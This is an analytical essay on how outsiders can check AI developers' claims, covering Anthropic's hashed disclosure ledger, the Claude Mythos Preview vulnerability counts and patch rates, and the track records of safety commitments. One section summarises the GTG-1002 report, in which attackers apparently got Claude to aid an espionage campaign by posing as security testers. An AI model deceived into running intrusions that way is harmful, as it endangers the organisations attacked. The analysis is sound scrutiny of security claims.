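The 135-day limit for any flaw that Anthropic had reported by 7 April, the day of the post, ran out by 20 August. A copy of the post from 17 July still listed all 15 codes, with none replaced by a document. This does not show that the company had missed a deadline, because a document would have been overdue by then only if Anthropic had reported the flaw before 4 March, and the post describes about a month's work up to 7 April. The test becomes much stricter after 20 August, when any code that still has no document is overdue if Anthropic had reported the flaw by the day of the post.

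The post does not give the dates of the reports. Anthropic had human reviewers check findings before it sent them out, and the reviewers had a long queue. If it reported a flaw only in June, the deadline for that flaw would fall in October. An outsider who found an unopened code in September could not tell whether the company had broken its promise. Anthropic could have fixed this by printing a latest possible date beside each code, which would have revealed nothing useful to an attacker.

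One of the 15 documents, whose code begins with b63304b2, would be particularly easy to check. Carlini and colleagues described an unpatched flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' programs separate on a shared computer. They did not name the product but said the flaw let a customer's program write into the host's memory where it should not. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, later thanked Anthropic for reporting a flaw in its virtual machine monitor, Firecracker, and Anthropic's public record describes that flaw in similar terms. The two may well be the same flaw, and reading the document would quickly show whether they are.

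### The public ledger and its dates

On 22 May Anthropic opened a public dashboard with a ledger of hashes. The next day, Coopersmith (2026) told an open-source security mailing list about it in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* and quoted its headline count of 1,596 disclosed vulnerabilities. An outside record like this makes the dashboard's date credible, but it doesn't date the individual hashes.

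Each ledger entry is a hash of a file describing one finding, computed with SHA-3-512, a longer version of the function used in April. The file gives the project, the flaw's location, a description, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings at the time. Its format is strict because one stray space would change the hash. If the outside security firm later revises a rating, Anthropic keeps the original visible. The file also contains a separate hash of the program that demonstrates the attack, so the company can commit to the program without publishing it. Because the April hashes came from a different function, a published ledger file cannot be checked against them, even if it describes the same flaw.

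The listed contents do not include a random addition. This is probably a small weakness, since a guesser would have to reproduce several paragraphs of description exactly. But it could matter for a sparse entry, because Anthropic leaves fields empty when it has no information for them.

The ledger guards well against quietly dropping failed claims, because Anthropic undertakes never to remove a hash, and a withdrawn entry stays in the list with its date. Anyone can count the withdrawals, but they often can't learn the reasons, because an entry withdrawn before its details become public shows only the hash and the date. Anthropic might have withdrawn it because the flaw was not real, because somebody else already knew about it, or because the company had edited the description and needed a new hash. The ledger also covers only the findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, which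 in November came to 7,349 of the models' 37,966 candidates.

The dates are the weakest part of the scheme. In the May wording of its *Disclosure ledger*, Anthropic promised to publish each hash "immediately as proof of possession" once an outside firm had validated the finding. According to a repost of Anthropic's text, the company also wrote that the ledger made it possible to prove a finding's "existence and commitment date". By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had added a qualification to the dashboard that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date it computed or first listed the hash.

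This candour is useful, but it means the printed date is not proof on its own. Garrity (2026) reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the ledger was not updated from its launch until about the end of August. Any hash Anthropic computed in June therefore stayed out of public view for weeks. He also found that the dates given for revealing findings did not match the days they appeared.

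Suppose another researcher publishes a flaw on 1 July, and an entry for the same flaw appears in the ledger in late August with a commitment date of 15 June. Anthropic may have found the flaw first, but the hash would look the same if it had written its description in July, after reading the other researcher's work. Such overlaps do happen. Garrity counted 18 revealed findings that the maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. None of this is evidence that Anthropic backdated anything, and if a hash were newer than its printed date, Anthropic might simply have edited the description and kept the original date. An outsider who needs to know who was first should use the earliest independently saved copy of the ledger and ignore the printed date.

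Anthropic could make the dates much easier to verify with almost no extra effort. It already publishes a hash of the data behind each version of the dashboard. If it also sent that hash to a public mailing list on the day of every update, outsiders could detect any later change to an old version. They could also confirm that each entry existed by that day without relying on the company.

Outsiders can also use saved copies to check promises about procedure. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they might eventually have to relax their human review of bug reports, and committed to announcing any change in advance. In May the dashboard had a category for unreviewed findings that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers "at their request". By November the label no longer included that phrase, and requests were only one of the reasons given in the explanation for reporting directly. This is not necessarily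 a breach, since Anthropic's own staff may have reviewed the findings that no outside firm had seen. But an outsider can look for an announcement that predates the change.

### Deadlines with exceptions

Even a precise date is a weak test if the company can move it. Anthropic may give a maintainer 14 more days if the maintainer is making progress on a fix. For flaws that attackers are already using, it aims for 7 days, with a possible 7 more. It may also depart from its timetable when a flaw affects many projects or is exceptionally complex to repair, or because of events beyond the company's control. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator and publishes when the normal period ends.

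Most of these exceptions are sensible, since a fixed deadline could expose users before their patch arrived. But they make breaches hard to identify. In June, Garrity counted ten findings that were still undisclosed after 90 days. Anthropic might have missed its deadline, granted extensions, or been waiting for users to install a recent patch. The company says it will communicate a change of deadline and the reason "as appropriate", which does not commit it to telling the public. A ledger entry such as "extended by 14 days at the maintainer's request" would let outsiders distinguish a permitted delay from a breach without describing the flaw.

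Secrecy agreements can interfere with disproof more seriously, because they may silence the people who have evidence. Anthropic at first required companies testing Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing to keep their discoveries confidential, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. It relaxed the rule after critics objected that smaller organisations were left exposed. A spokeswoman said the partners had asked for the agreements, Tech Brew reported. That is plausible, since few companies want customers to read about security flaws in their products. But the original terms gave the roughly 50 organisations best placed to contradict Anthropic's account less freedom to do so.

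### The GTG-1002 espionage report

Claims about attacks are harder to open to disproof than claims about software flaws, because they may not lead to a patch or public record. One example is the espionage campaign that Anthropic later cited to investors. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese group it calls GTG-1002. According to the report, the attackers got Claude to cooperate by telling it that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They then used Claude Code to search their targets' systems for weaknesses, break in, and sort through stolen data.

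Anthropic's most striking claim was that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work without human help. It based this on the pace, volume and pattern of activity, and cited thousands of requests, arriving at several a second, as proof that the AI was working autonomously. That speed suggests that no person was typing each instruction, but it is weaker evidence of how much of the work people had done beforehand, when they chose the targets and built the system that sent the requests.

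The percentage also lacks a clear denominator. Anthropic does not explain whether it counted requests, completed tasks or hours, and it describes the human share as 10 to 20% of "total effort", which is not the same as tactical work. The report gives times for two examples. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, and in the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, Claude's share in these examples could be anywhere from 86% to 99%. A count of decisions might give a much lower figure, because people approved the move to active attacks, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. Even with the full logs, an outsider could not show that "80 to 90%" was wrong without knowing what it was a percentage of.

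Security specialists also criticised the report for omitting indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses and the hashes of malicious files, that other organisations can use to search their own records for the same attackers. Companies that investigate intrusions commonly publish these indicators, and a possible victim could have used them to find independent evidence of the campaign. Because the report left them out, most readers had only Anthropic's word that the attack had happened and that the group it named was responsible.

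Anthropic did share information privately with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, and there are reasonable arguments for not publishing it. Attackers can use a published list to see which of their addresses to abandon, and some traces can identify a victim. The attackers also relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools, whose file hashes would turn up in many legitimate security tests. Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, so it may have held fewer traces than the victims did.

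These arguments for secrecy are weaker for the addresses the attackers used to control their tools or confirm that a break-in had worked. Those addresses would be far more distinctive, and the attackers already had reason to suspect they had been noticed, because Anthropic had banned their accounts. The arguments also weaken as the traces go out of date. In November 2025, Anthropic could have added random data to the list, published a hash of the result, announced a date for releasing the list itself, and asked one of the authorities it had informed to confirm that the evidence was genuine.

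To make the 80 to 90% figure testable, Anthropic would have had to publish its counting rule, the totals for each stage of the operation, and the version of Claude involved. Even a full list of indicators would not have tested the figure, since a network address does not show whether a person or an AI chose the next step. Anthropic could have published the counting rule, totals, and version without naming any victims, and the attackers already knew how many requests they had sent.

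## The Claude Mythos vulnerability claims, followed from announcement to patch

Anthropic's main evidence for the power of Claude Mythos Preview was the number of software flaws the model had found. To judge that evidence, a reader has to separate four claims: the flaws are real, they are severe, the model found them unaided, and no other model could have found them. Anthropic did not state the last claim outright, but withholding Mythos Preview protects people much less if attackers can find the same flaws with a model they already have.

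### The counts from April to November

In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had found "thousands" more flaws of high or critical severity. For most of these, they had only Claude's severity rating. Human reviewers had read 198 of the reports, and their ratings matched Claude's exactly in 89% and came within one level in 98%. If the same agreement held for the rest, Anthropic would have found more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones.

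On 22 May, Anthropic published fuller counts from its own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Before any human review, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic's staff had reviewed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, and 1,094 (62.4%) to be real and high or critical.

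Anthropic's dashboard covers findings of every severity, so its totals differ slightly. The table compares the May version with the version of 2 November.

| Stage | 22 May | Share surviving | 2 November | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 8.3% of candidates | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Judged valid | 1,726 | 90.8% of reviewed | 6,009 | 94.2% of reviewed |
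| Reported after outside review | 467 | 27.1% of valid | 1,862 | 31.0% of valid |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 4.9% of candidates | 3,225 | 8.5% of candidates |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 6.9% of candidates | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Maintainer replied | 1,451 | 90.9% of reports | 3,635 | 71.5% of reports |
| Patched | 97 | 6.1% of reports | 629 | 12.4% of reports |

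At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still quoted the same totals for reports and patches.

By November, 1.7% of the candidates had led to a patch, up from 0.4% in May. The share was low partly because Anthropic had not yet told maintainers about 87% of the candidates. The share of reports that led to a patch is a fairer measure, and it doubled. The November totals also include findings by other Claude models, so not all of the growth is due to Mythos Preview.

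Anthropic has separate figures for the companies that joined Project Glasswing and searched their own software. By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Some news coverage merged the two sets of figures. For instance, The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* placed the partners' 10,000 flaws in the 1,000 open-source projects.

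In October Anthropic said that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of any severity between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The company expected the true total to be at least five times higher, because it had surveyed only some of its partners. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports that the survey covered 33 organisations and that there had been over 9,300 patches, about 7% of the roughly 135,000 flaws found by the partners and Anthropic. Outsiders can do little to test these numbers, because Anthropic's ledger covers only open-source software. The fivefold estimate is especially doubtful, because partners that had found many flaws may have been more willing to answer the survey.

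### Why valid findings can go unpatched

A true positive rate of 94.2% and a patch rate of 12.4% can both be correct, because Anthropic counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers won't fix as true positives. Maintainers may leave a real flaw unfixed because it is in code that rarely runs, or because the project does not try to prevent that kind of attack. For example, if reviewers confirm 94 out of 100 findings, but 20 of those are duplicates and maintainers decline to fix 10 more, there can be at most 64 patches.

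By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, and Anthropic had reported 1,862 of them to maintainers after such a review. Some of the other 4,147 were presumably duplicates. Others were waiting because Anthropic lacked the capacity to report them.

The 94.2% does not apply to the 63% of reports that Anthropic sent to maintainers without outside review. Anthropic warns on the dashboard that these may contain false positives. It also concedes that the number of patches is a more reliable measure of impact than the number of true positives, though a slow one.

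In May Anthropic said the number of patches was low because most reports were still inside the 90-day disclosure period, some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked the company to slow down.

The 90-day period no longer explains much of the shortfall in patches. By 2 November, the 1,596 reports that Anthropic had sent by 22 May were all more than five months old. Anthropic knew of only 629 patches in total, so at least 60% of those reports had no known patch, unless many of them later turned out to be duplicates. In mid-November the company gave maintainers 30 more days on serious flaws that had passed the deadline, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026).

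Anthropic also wrote in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include flaws that had already been patched, and early in a project those are bound to be the ones that were quickest to fix.

Human review remained the bottleneck. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that by 8 October Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. The company then launched OSS Scanner, which lets maintainers request a scan and check the findings themselves. In April, Anthropic had promised to have people validate every report before sending it. With OSS Scanner, maintainers get warnings sooner but take on that work. They join voluntarily, so this seems fair as long as they know how many false alarms to expect.

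### What the reviewed findings suggest about the rest

In May Anthropic used its reviewed findings to estimate how many of the others were real flaws. If reviewers confirmed 62.4% of all 6,202 high or critical candidates, the total would be nearly 3,900 flaws.

This reasoning works if the reviewed findings resemble the unreviewed ones, and selecting findings for review at random is the surest way to achieve that. With a random sample of 1,752, the total would very probably lie between 3,750 and 4,000. But Anthropic gave priority to the findings that looked most serious. Suppose a model produces 1,000 candidates, and reviewers start with the 200 that look worst and confirm 90% of them. If only half of the other 800 are real, the model has found 580 real flaws, but applying the 90% rate to all 1,000 would give an estimate of 900.

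The share of reported flaws that prove real also depends on the type of flaw. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on errors in how programs use memory, partly because a standard tool can confirm such errors automatically. They had earlier sent 112 memory errors found by the older Claude Opus 4.6 to Firefox, and all were real. Logic errors, such as a faulty check of who may read a file, are usually harder to confirm, so a rate based on memory errors may be too high for a mixed set of flaws.

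Anthropic partly respected this limit by applying its rate only to candidates that Claude had rated high or critical. Nothing in the May review supports a similar estimate for the other 16,817 candidates.

The 198 reports from April poorly predicted the accuracy of Claude's severity ratings in the May review. Claude had rated all 1,752 findings in that review high or critical, but reviewers gave only 62.4% of them either rating, so Claude's exact rating was right at most 62.4% of the time. Excluding false alarms raises that maximum to 69%, still far below April's 89%.

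### VulnCheck's cross-check and Anthropic's corrections

In September Garrity found that Anthropic's published totals did not match. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched findings, but its ledger marked only 202 as fixed. Anthropic listed 70 CVE records in one place and 82 in another. Its two lists of GitHub advisories, which are notices that maintainers publish on the code-hosting site, had 49 and 77 entries. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells vulnerability data and may gain if customers distrust figures from elsewhere, but anyone could look up the numbers he compared.

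Some of these gaps may exist because Anthropic does not list an advisory until the finding's disclosure period has ended. Garrity suspected, without direct evidence, that Anthropic had used AI to prepare the ledger and had not checked the result enough.

He returned to the subject in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September, for a total of 217, and he called this "a staggering failure". But Anthropic's dashboard count of patches rose by 208 over the same period, from 421 to 629, so the ledger's small gain does not show that fixes had stalled. The ledger's lower count is still safer for an outsider to use, because readers can look up each revealed entry.

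Garrity also appears to have misread the duplicates. The ledger listed 2 duplicates in September and 1,654 in November (his post also gives 1,670), and he took the rise as a sign that others were finding the flaws first. But in the ledger, Anthropic uses "duplicate" for a finding that repeats another of its own. Duplicates made up 23% of the 7,349 entries, which is good evidence that Anthropic had been overcounting.

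He asked how the true positive rate could rise to 94.2% while duplicates accumulated. Under the same definition, reviewers can confirm the same real flaw twice, and both confirmations raise the rate.

Anthropic made some corrections of its own. On 2 November it lowered its totals for all reports, direct reports and maintainers' replies after finding that many reports were duplicates, which suggests that it cared about more than impressive totals. Its count of unreviewed reports fell from nearly 5,000 in October to 3,225 in November, and the newly marked duplicates could account for most of that drop. Garrity had pointed out in June that the ledger omitted CVE-2026-4747, the only flaw with a CVE number in the original announcement, and Anthropic had added it to the dashboard by November.

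### Are the flaws real?

Thousands of the vulnerabilities attributed to Claude Mythos are almost certainly real. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 by November, and if 23% of those were duplicates, more than 4,600 would remain. Anthropic pays these firms, which is a reason for some caution, but it does not pay the maintainers, who had patched 629 of the flaws.

Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox 150 browser while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's May update. That was over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, an Anthropic marketing page, puts the 271 at more than 20 times Mozilla's monthly average. Mozilla's engineers had to spend time on every fix, so they had little reason to accept false alarms. However, Anthropic does not say how much effort went into each search, and a longer search with the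 older model might have narrowed the gap.

The results for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, were much worse. In May its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received a report with five findings from Mythos Preview. Garrity counts three false positives, one ordinary bug and one confirmed vulnerability. Even if the ordinary bug counts as valid, two out of five is far below 90.6%. If nine in ten of the model's findings were real in every project, a set of five would contain two or fewer real findings less than 1% of the time.

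But curl is an atypical project. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that Stenberg considered the claims about Mythos marketing, while others in the industry thought the result reflected how secure curl already was. Both views have some merit. When programmers have already removed most of the flaws from a piece of code, few of the reports from a model that raises its usual number of false alarms will be real flaws, even if the model works as well as it does elsewhere. According to Security Affairs' *The world's most "Dangerous" AI, Anthropic's Mythos, found only one flaw*, Stenberg did not use the model himself and saw only the report it had generated. He still expected projects that had never used AI tools to find a "huge number" of flaws with them.

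But curl still had flaws in May. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), Stenberg announced that the October release would fix 22 vulnerabilities, including one serious enough to bring the release forward. Some were probably already in the code when Mythos Preview examined it, in which case the scan missed them.

Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes how curl then enrolled in OSS Scanner and, on 5 November, received 45 vulnerability reports in a single automated email. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers had assessed 25 of the 34 reports they had published, deciding that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirming six as low severity. About a quarter of the assessed reports were therefore real, close to the one in five from May. No human had reviewed the reports before they were sent, and Anthropic's email rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, so they differed greatly from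 the findings behind the 94.2%. They give a better idea than those findings of what the unreviewed candidates might contain, at least in code that people have examined carefully. By November, outside firms had yet to review 31,590 candidates, and nobody yet knows how many of those are real.

### Are they severe?

Some of the flaws are severe. CVE-2026-4747 let an attacker on the network take complete control of a machine running FreeBSD, an operating system, without a password. But two of the three discoveries that Carlini and colleagues described at length were less dangerous than their age or location suggested. They said one, a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, was not critical and would be hard to turn into a working attack. The other was in a virtual machine monitor, and the model failed to produce a working attack for it.

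The November dashboard compares Claude's severity ratings with those of the outside firms for 1,868 findings. The ratings matched exactly in 88% of cases, almost the same as the 89% from April. When Claude rated a finding high or critical, the firms also rated it high or critical 96% of the time. This seems to contradict the 62.4% from May, but the difference probably reflects selection. The comparison covers only findings in Anthropic's ledger, which are those it had reported or planned to report. Most false alarms never enter the ledger, and Anthropic reports the more serious flaws first. The May figure is therefore a better guide to the reliability of Claude's initial ratings.

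Claude's highest rating, critical, was its least reliable. It gave that rating to 302 of the 1,868 findings, and the firms agreed on 170 of them. In total, the firms rated 189 findings critical and 1,222 high. In April, Anthropic had estimated more than a thousand critical flaws. Seven months later, the public record contained less than a fifth of that number confirmed as critical by an outside firm. The estimate may still prove correct, because it also covered commercial software and the firms have many candidates left to review.

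Maintainers were more sceptical than the firms. Garrity found that, among findings for which the ledger gave both Claude's rating and the maintainer's, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical and maintainers 51.3%. He did not state how many findings this covered, and maintainers choose whether to rate a finding, so the figures may not hold for the other findings. Maintainers know best how people use their software, but they may prefer not to alarm their users.

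Anthropic replies that maintainers apply rules specific to their own projects, which Claude does not have access to when it rates a flaw. This reasonably explains the gap, but it also means that a user should trust the maintainer's rating over Claude's. Garrity also complained that Anthropic does not publish the individual scores behind its ratings, such as the score for how easily an attacker could reach the flaw. With those scores, an outsider could see why two assessors disagreed.

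By a rough calculation, the word "thousands" in the April claim was probably accurate, even though Claude's ratings considerably overstated how serious the flaws were. Of the 6,202 candidates that Claude rated high or critical in May, about 5,600 would be real at the 90.6% rate. Removing 23% as duplicates would leave about 4,300. If maintainers then agreed with Claude's serious ratings 56% of the time, as Garrity's percentages suggest, about 2,400 would remain. All three rates come from unrepresentative samples.

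VulnCheck also looked at whether attackers had used the flaws. It attributed 442 CVE records to Anthropic, about 0.5% of those published in 2026, and found evidence of real attacks for two. The low number is weak evidence that the flaws were minor, because one would also expect few attacks if Anthropic had kept serious flaws secret until maintainers fixed them.

### Did the model find them unaided?

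Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview had found almost all the flaws "without any human intervention after an initial prompt". Their description of a typical search makes clear what this covers:

1. Staff put a project and its source code in an isolated computing environment.
2. Claude ranked the project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely each was to contain an interesting flaw.
3. Many copies of Mythos Preview, each concentrating on a different file, received a short instruction to find a vulnerability.
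4. Each copy read the code, ran the program to test its suspicions, and wrote a report if it found something.
5. Another copy judged whether the reported flaw was real and important enough to pursue.

People chose the projects, designed the procedure and supplied the tools, but by this account nobody told the model where the flaws were. Carlini and colleagues also say that Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked the model for attacks in the evening and had a complete, working one by the next morning. If that is typical, the model did not depend on an expert user.

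People did most of the work after the search. Reviewers reproduced each flaw, reassessed its severity, checked whether a fix already existed and wrote a detailed report for the maintainer. "Unaided" therefore fairly describes the discovery of a flaw, but not the process that led to a patch.

Outsiders have to take most of this on trust, but Anthropic could make the claim much easier to check by letting an outside firm pick some patched flaws at random and publish the complete logs of the searches that found them. Once a patch is widely installed, the logs would give attackers little they could not learn from the patch.

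The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has provided some indirect support. In April it tested Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve hidden text, and on simulated multi-step attacks. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the model did better than earlier ones but could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own. According to Anthropic, the institute had reported by 22 May that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated attacks.

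These tests make it more believable that the model can carry out long technical tasks without guidance. But they measure a different skill from the one behind Anthropic's counts. The designers of a simulated network know it contains a way in, whereas a model searching an operating system may be looking for a flaw that isn't there.

### Could other models have found them?

For many of the flaws, the answer is probably yes. Carlini and colleagues themselves wrote in April that Opus 4.6, which the public could already use, had found serious flaws "almost everywhere we looked". They advised defenders to start searching with the models then on sale, including those of other companies. Other searchers have also reached the same flaws independently. Garrity reports that the security company Aisle found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix for it well before Anthropic reported it. (OpenSSL is software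 that encrypts much of the internet's traffic.)

Aisle's experiment with small, cheap models is weaker evidence because Aisle showed them the faulty section of code, which removed the hardest part of the search. Suppose one of a program's 1,000 sections is faulty, and a small model flags 90% of faulty sections and 10% of sound ones. The model will look excellent if it is shown only the faulty section. But if it has to examine the whole program, it will also raise about 100 false alarms, which a human reviewer will have to sort through to find the real fault.

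The objection is strong, but Anthropic also narrowed the search by directing each copy of Mythos Preview to a particular file. The two tests still differ greatly, because a file is much larger than the section Aisle supplied, and Anthropic's copies covered many files that had no flaw. A fair comparison would give every model the same complete programs and the same budget, then count both the real flaws and the false alarms. It should also include programs whose flaws the maintainers had already fixed, to see whether a model still reports those flaws.

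Anthropic's case for a large advance is more about exploiting flaws than finding them. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company was most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks and combine them into a complete break-in. Aisle's experiment does not refute this, since a model can recognise a flaw without being able to exploit it. Anthropic's evidence includes Mythos Preview's large lead over Opus 4.6 in the Firefox test and its first place on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two benchmarks whose development Anthropic had supported.

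The British institute's view was more measured. In a passage reprinted in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it called the model "a step up over previous frontier models" at a time when models' cyber skills were already improving quickly. Such a lead can matter a great deal to defenders for some months and then disappear. Anthropic itself wrote in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. In November it shortened its disclosure deadlines, partly because when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

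## What a developer's past conduct says about its next claim

By November 2026, readers could compare Anthropic's April statements about software flaws with what reviewers and maintainers later found. Other developers have similar records of promises, forecasts and admissions. These records help readers estimate how far to trust a developer's next statement, as long as they count the right things.

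Suppose a developer has made ten promises that have fallen due, and it kept eight. A reader who knows nothing else about the company can start from a uniform prior, which treats every possible rate of keeping promises, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives the most weight to rates near 80%, because they make eight out of ten most probable, but leaves some weight on the rest. Averaging over all the rates gives the chance that the developer will keep its next promise:

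(promises kept + 1) ÷ (promises due + 2) = (8 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2) = 0.75

The formula works as if the reader had already seen one promise kept and one broken. It gives 50% for a developer with no record and 79% for one that kept 80 promises out of 100. A longer record narrows the uncertainty. If a developer has kept eight promises out of ten, there is a 95% chance that its true rate lies between 48% and 94%. With 80 kept out of 100, the range is 71% to 87%.

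### What the average hides

The formula treats all promises alike. Suppose eight of the ten were easy to keep, such as joining an industry forum, and two were hard to keep, such as delaying a profitable release. If the developer kept all the easy promises and broke both hard ones, applying the formula separately to each kind gives a 90% chance that it will keep the next easy promise and a 25% chance that it will keep the next hard one. Pooling all ten gives 75%, which is too low for an easy promise and too high for a hard one.

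A change of leadership causes a similar problem. Suppose the company kept all seven promises that fell due under its old safety chief but only one of three under the new one. The new chief's record alone gives an estimate of 40%, while the full record gives 75%. The older promises are still relevant because the new chief works for the same owners and under the same commercial pressure, so a sensible estimate lies between the two.

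Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that two successive heads of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks, had left the post within a year. OpenAI replied that a staff committee with a rotating chair now governed this work, and that this arrangement would combine continuity with fresh views. A former employee told the publication, "I could never really tell what we had promised". If that uncertainty was typical, even insiders would have struggled to judge whether the company had kept its promises.

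Many promises are too vague for anybody to judge whether they were kept. Suppose the developer in the example made ten more promises that vague. If it in fact kept them all, the estimated chance that it will keep its next promise should be 86%, and if it broke them all, 41%. A company has the most reason to be vague when it doubts that it can deliver, so the promises that outsiders can judge probably make its record look better than it is.

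### Trust built on small matters

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied what happens when someone must repeatedly decide whether to trust a person whose motives are unclear. In his models, people can show that they are reliable only through their actions. Friends and enemies therefore both have reason to be accurate at first, but an enemy may eventually benefit from exploiting the trust it has earned.

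Suppose half of all developers always report the truth, and the other half are opportunists. An opportunist can gain $1 million by lying about a minor test this year, and $50 million by lying next year about whether its model is safe for hospitals. Customers discover each lie afterwards and never believe that developer again.

An opportunist will tell the truth about the minor test, because lying would gain it $1 million and cost it the chance of $50 million. Every developer then has a perfect record when it makes the hospital claim, so the customer is still only 50% sure that this one is candid. If a fifth of the opportunists were too impatient to wait and lied about the minor test, a clean record would raise that to 56%. But if both lies were worth the same, most opportunists would probably take the money at once, and a clean record would be much stronger evidence of candor. A record is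 therefore most informative when the developer had about as much to gain from cheating in the past as it has now.

Customers can sometimes control how fast the stakes rise. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) analyses repeated cheap talk in which one side sets the stakes, and finds that the stakes increase over time when the two sides' interests may conflict sharply. The listener in that game knows how large the conflict is, whereas a hospital usually does not. But a hospital can still start small, by letting a developer's system book appointments before it handles patient records. If each step is only slightly larger than the last, an opportunist gains little by waiting and is more likely to cheat early, when the hospital has less to lose.

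Some safety promises become harder to keep even though their wording stays the same. A promise to stop development if a model becomes too dangerous requires nothing of a developer while its models are weak, but keeping it becomes very expensive when a model gets close to the limit. Years of easy compliance are therefore a poor guide to what the developer will do at that point.

### How outsiders have scored the promises

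In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each quoting their wording. The researchers looked only for evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored all 480 company-question pairs and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%.

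A zero in this study means only that the scorers found too little public evidence. The companies had promised to report publicly on just one of the eight commitments, so they could have honoured the others in private. The scores for protecting model weights are especially hard to interpret, because a company has good reason to keep its defences secret. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which is given zero in one part of the paper and full marks in another.

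High scores can mislead too. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, many because they made no models that produce either. The scorers also gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company acted inconsistently elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

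Some companies had published accounts of how they met the commitments, and the scorers rejected parts of them. Meta counted its public releases about its models as sharing information with other companies and governments. The commitment was worded loosely enough to allow that reading, but the scorers required more than public information. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws but did not state that the rewards covered its AI systems, so its claim lacked evidence.

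The promise that 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 was easier to check because it had a deadline. They would publish policies for managing severe risks by 10 February 2025. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, announced that ten of the 16 had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave six companies an F. That December, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, released *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which listed 12 companies with published policies. The list did not include six of the original 16: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

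Publishing a safety policy is easy, since the company decides what goes into it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compared the 12 policies with 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. A policy that combined the best parts of all 12 would have scored 51%, so most companies could improve a lot by copying their rivals. Many of the policies used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development, which makes them easy to follow. California now fines developers that break their own policies, which gives companies a reason to keep their commitments but also to make fewer of them.

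The latest broad scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, each weighting the indicators as they saw fit. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute also sent the companies 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, and the other four lost marks because replying was one of the indicators.

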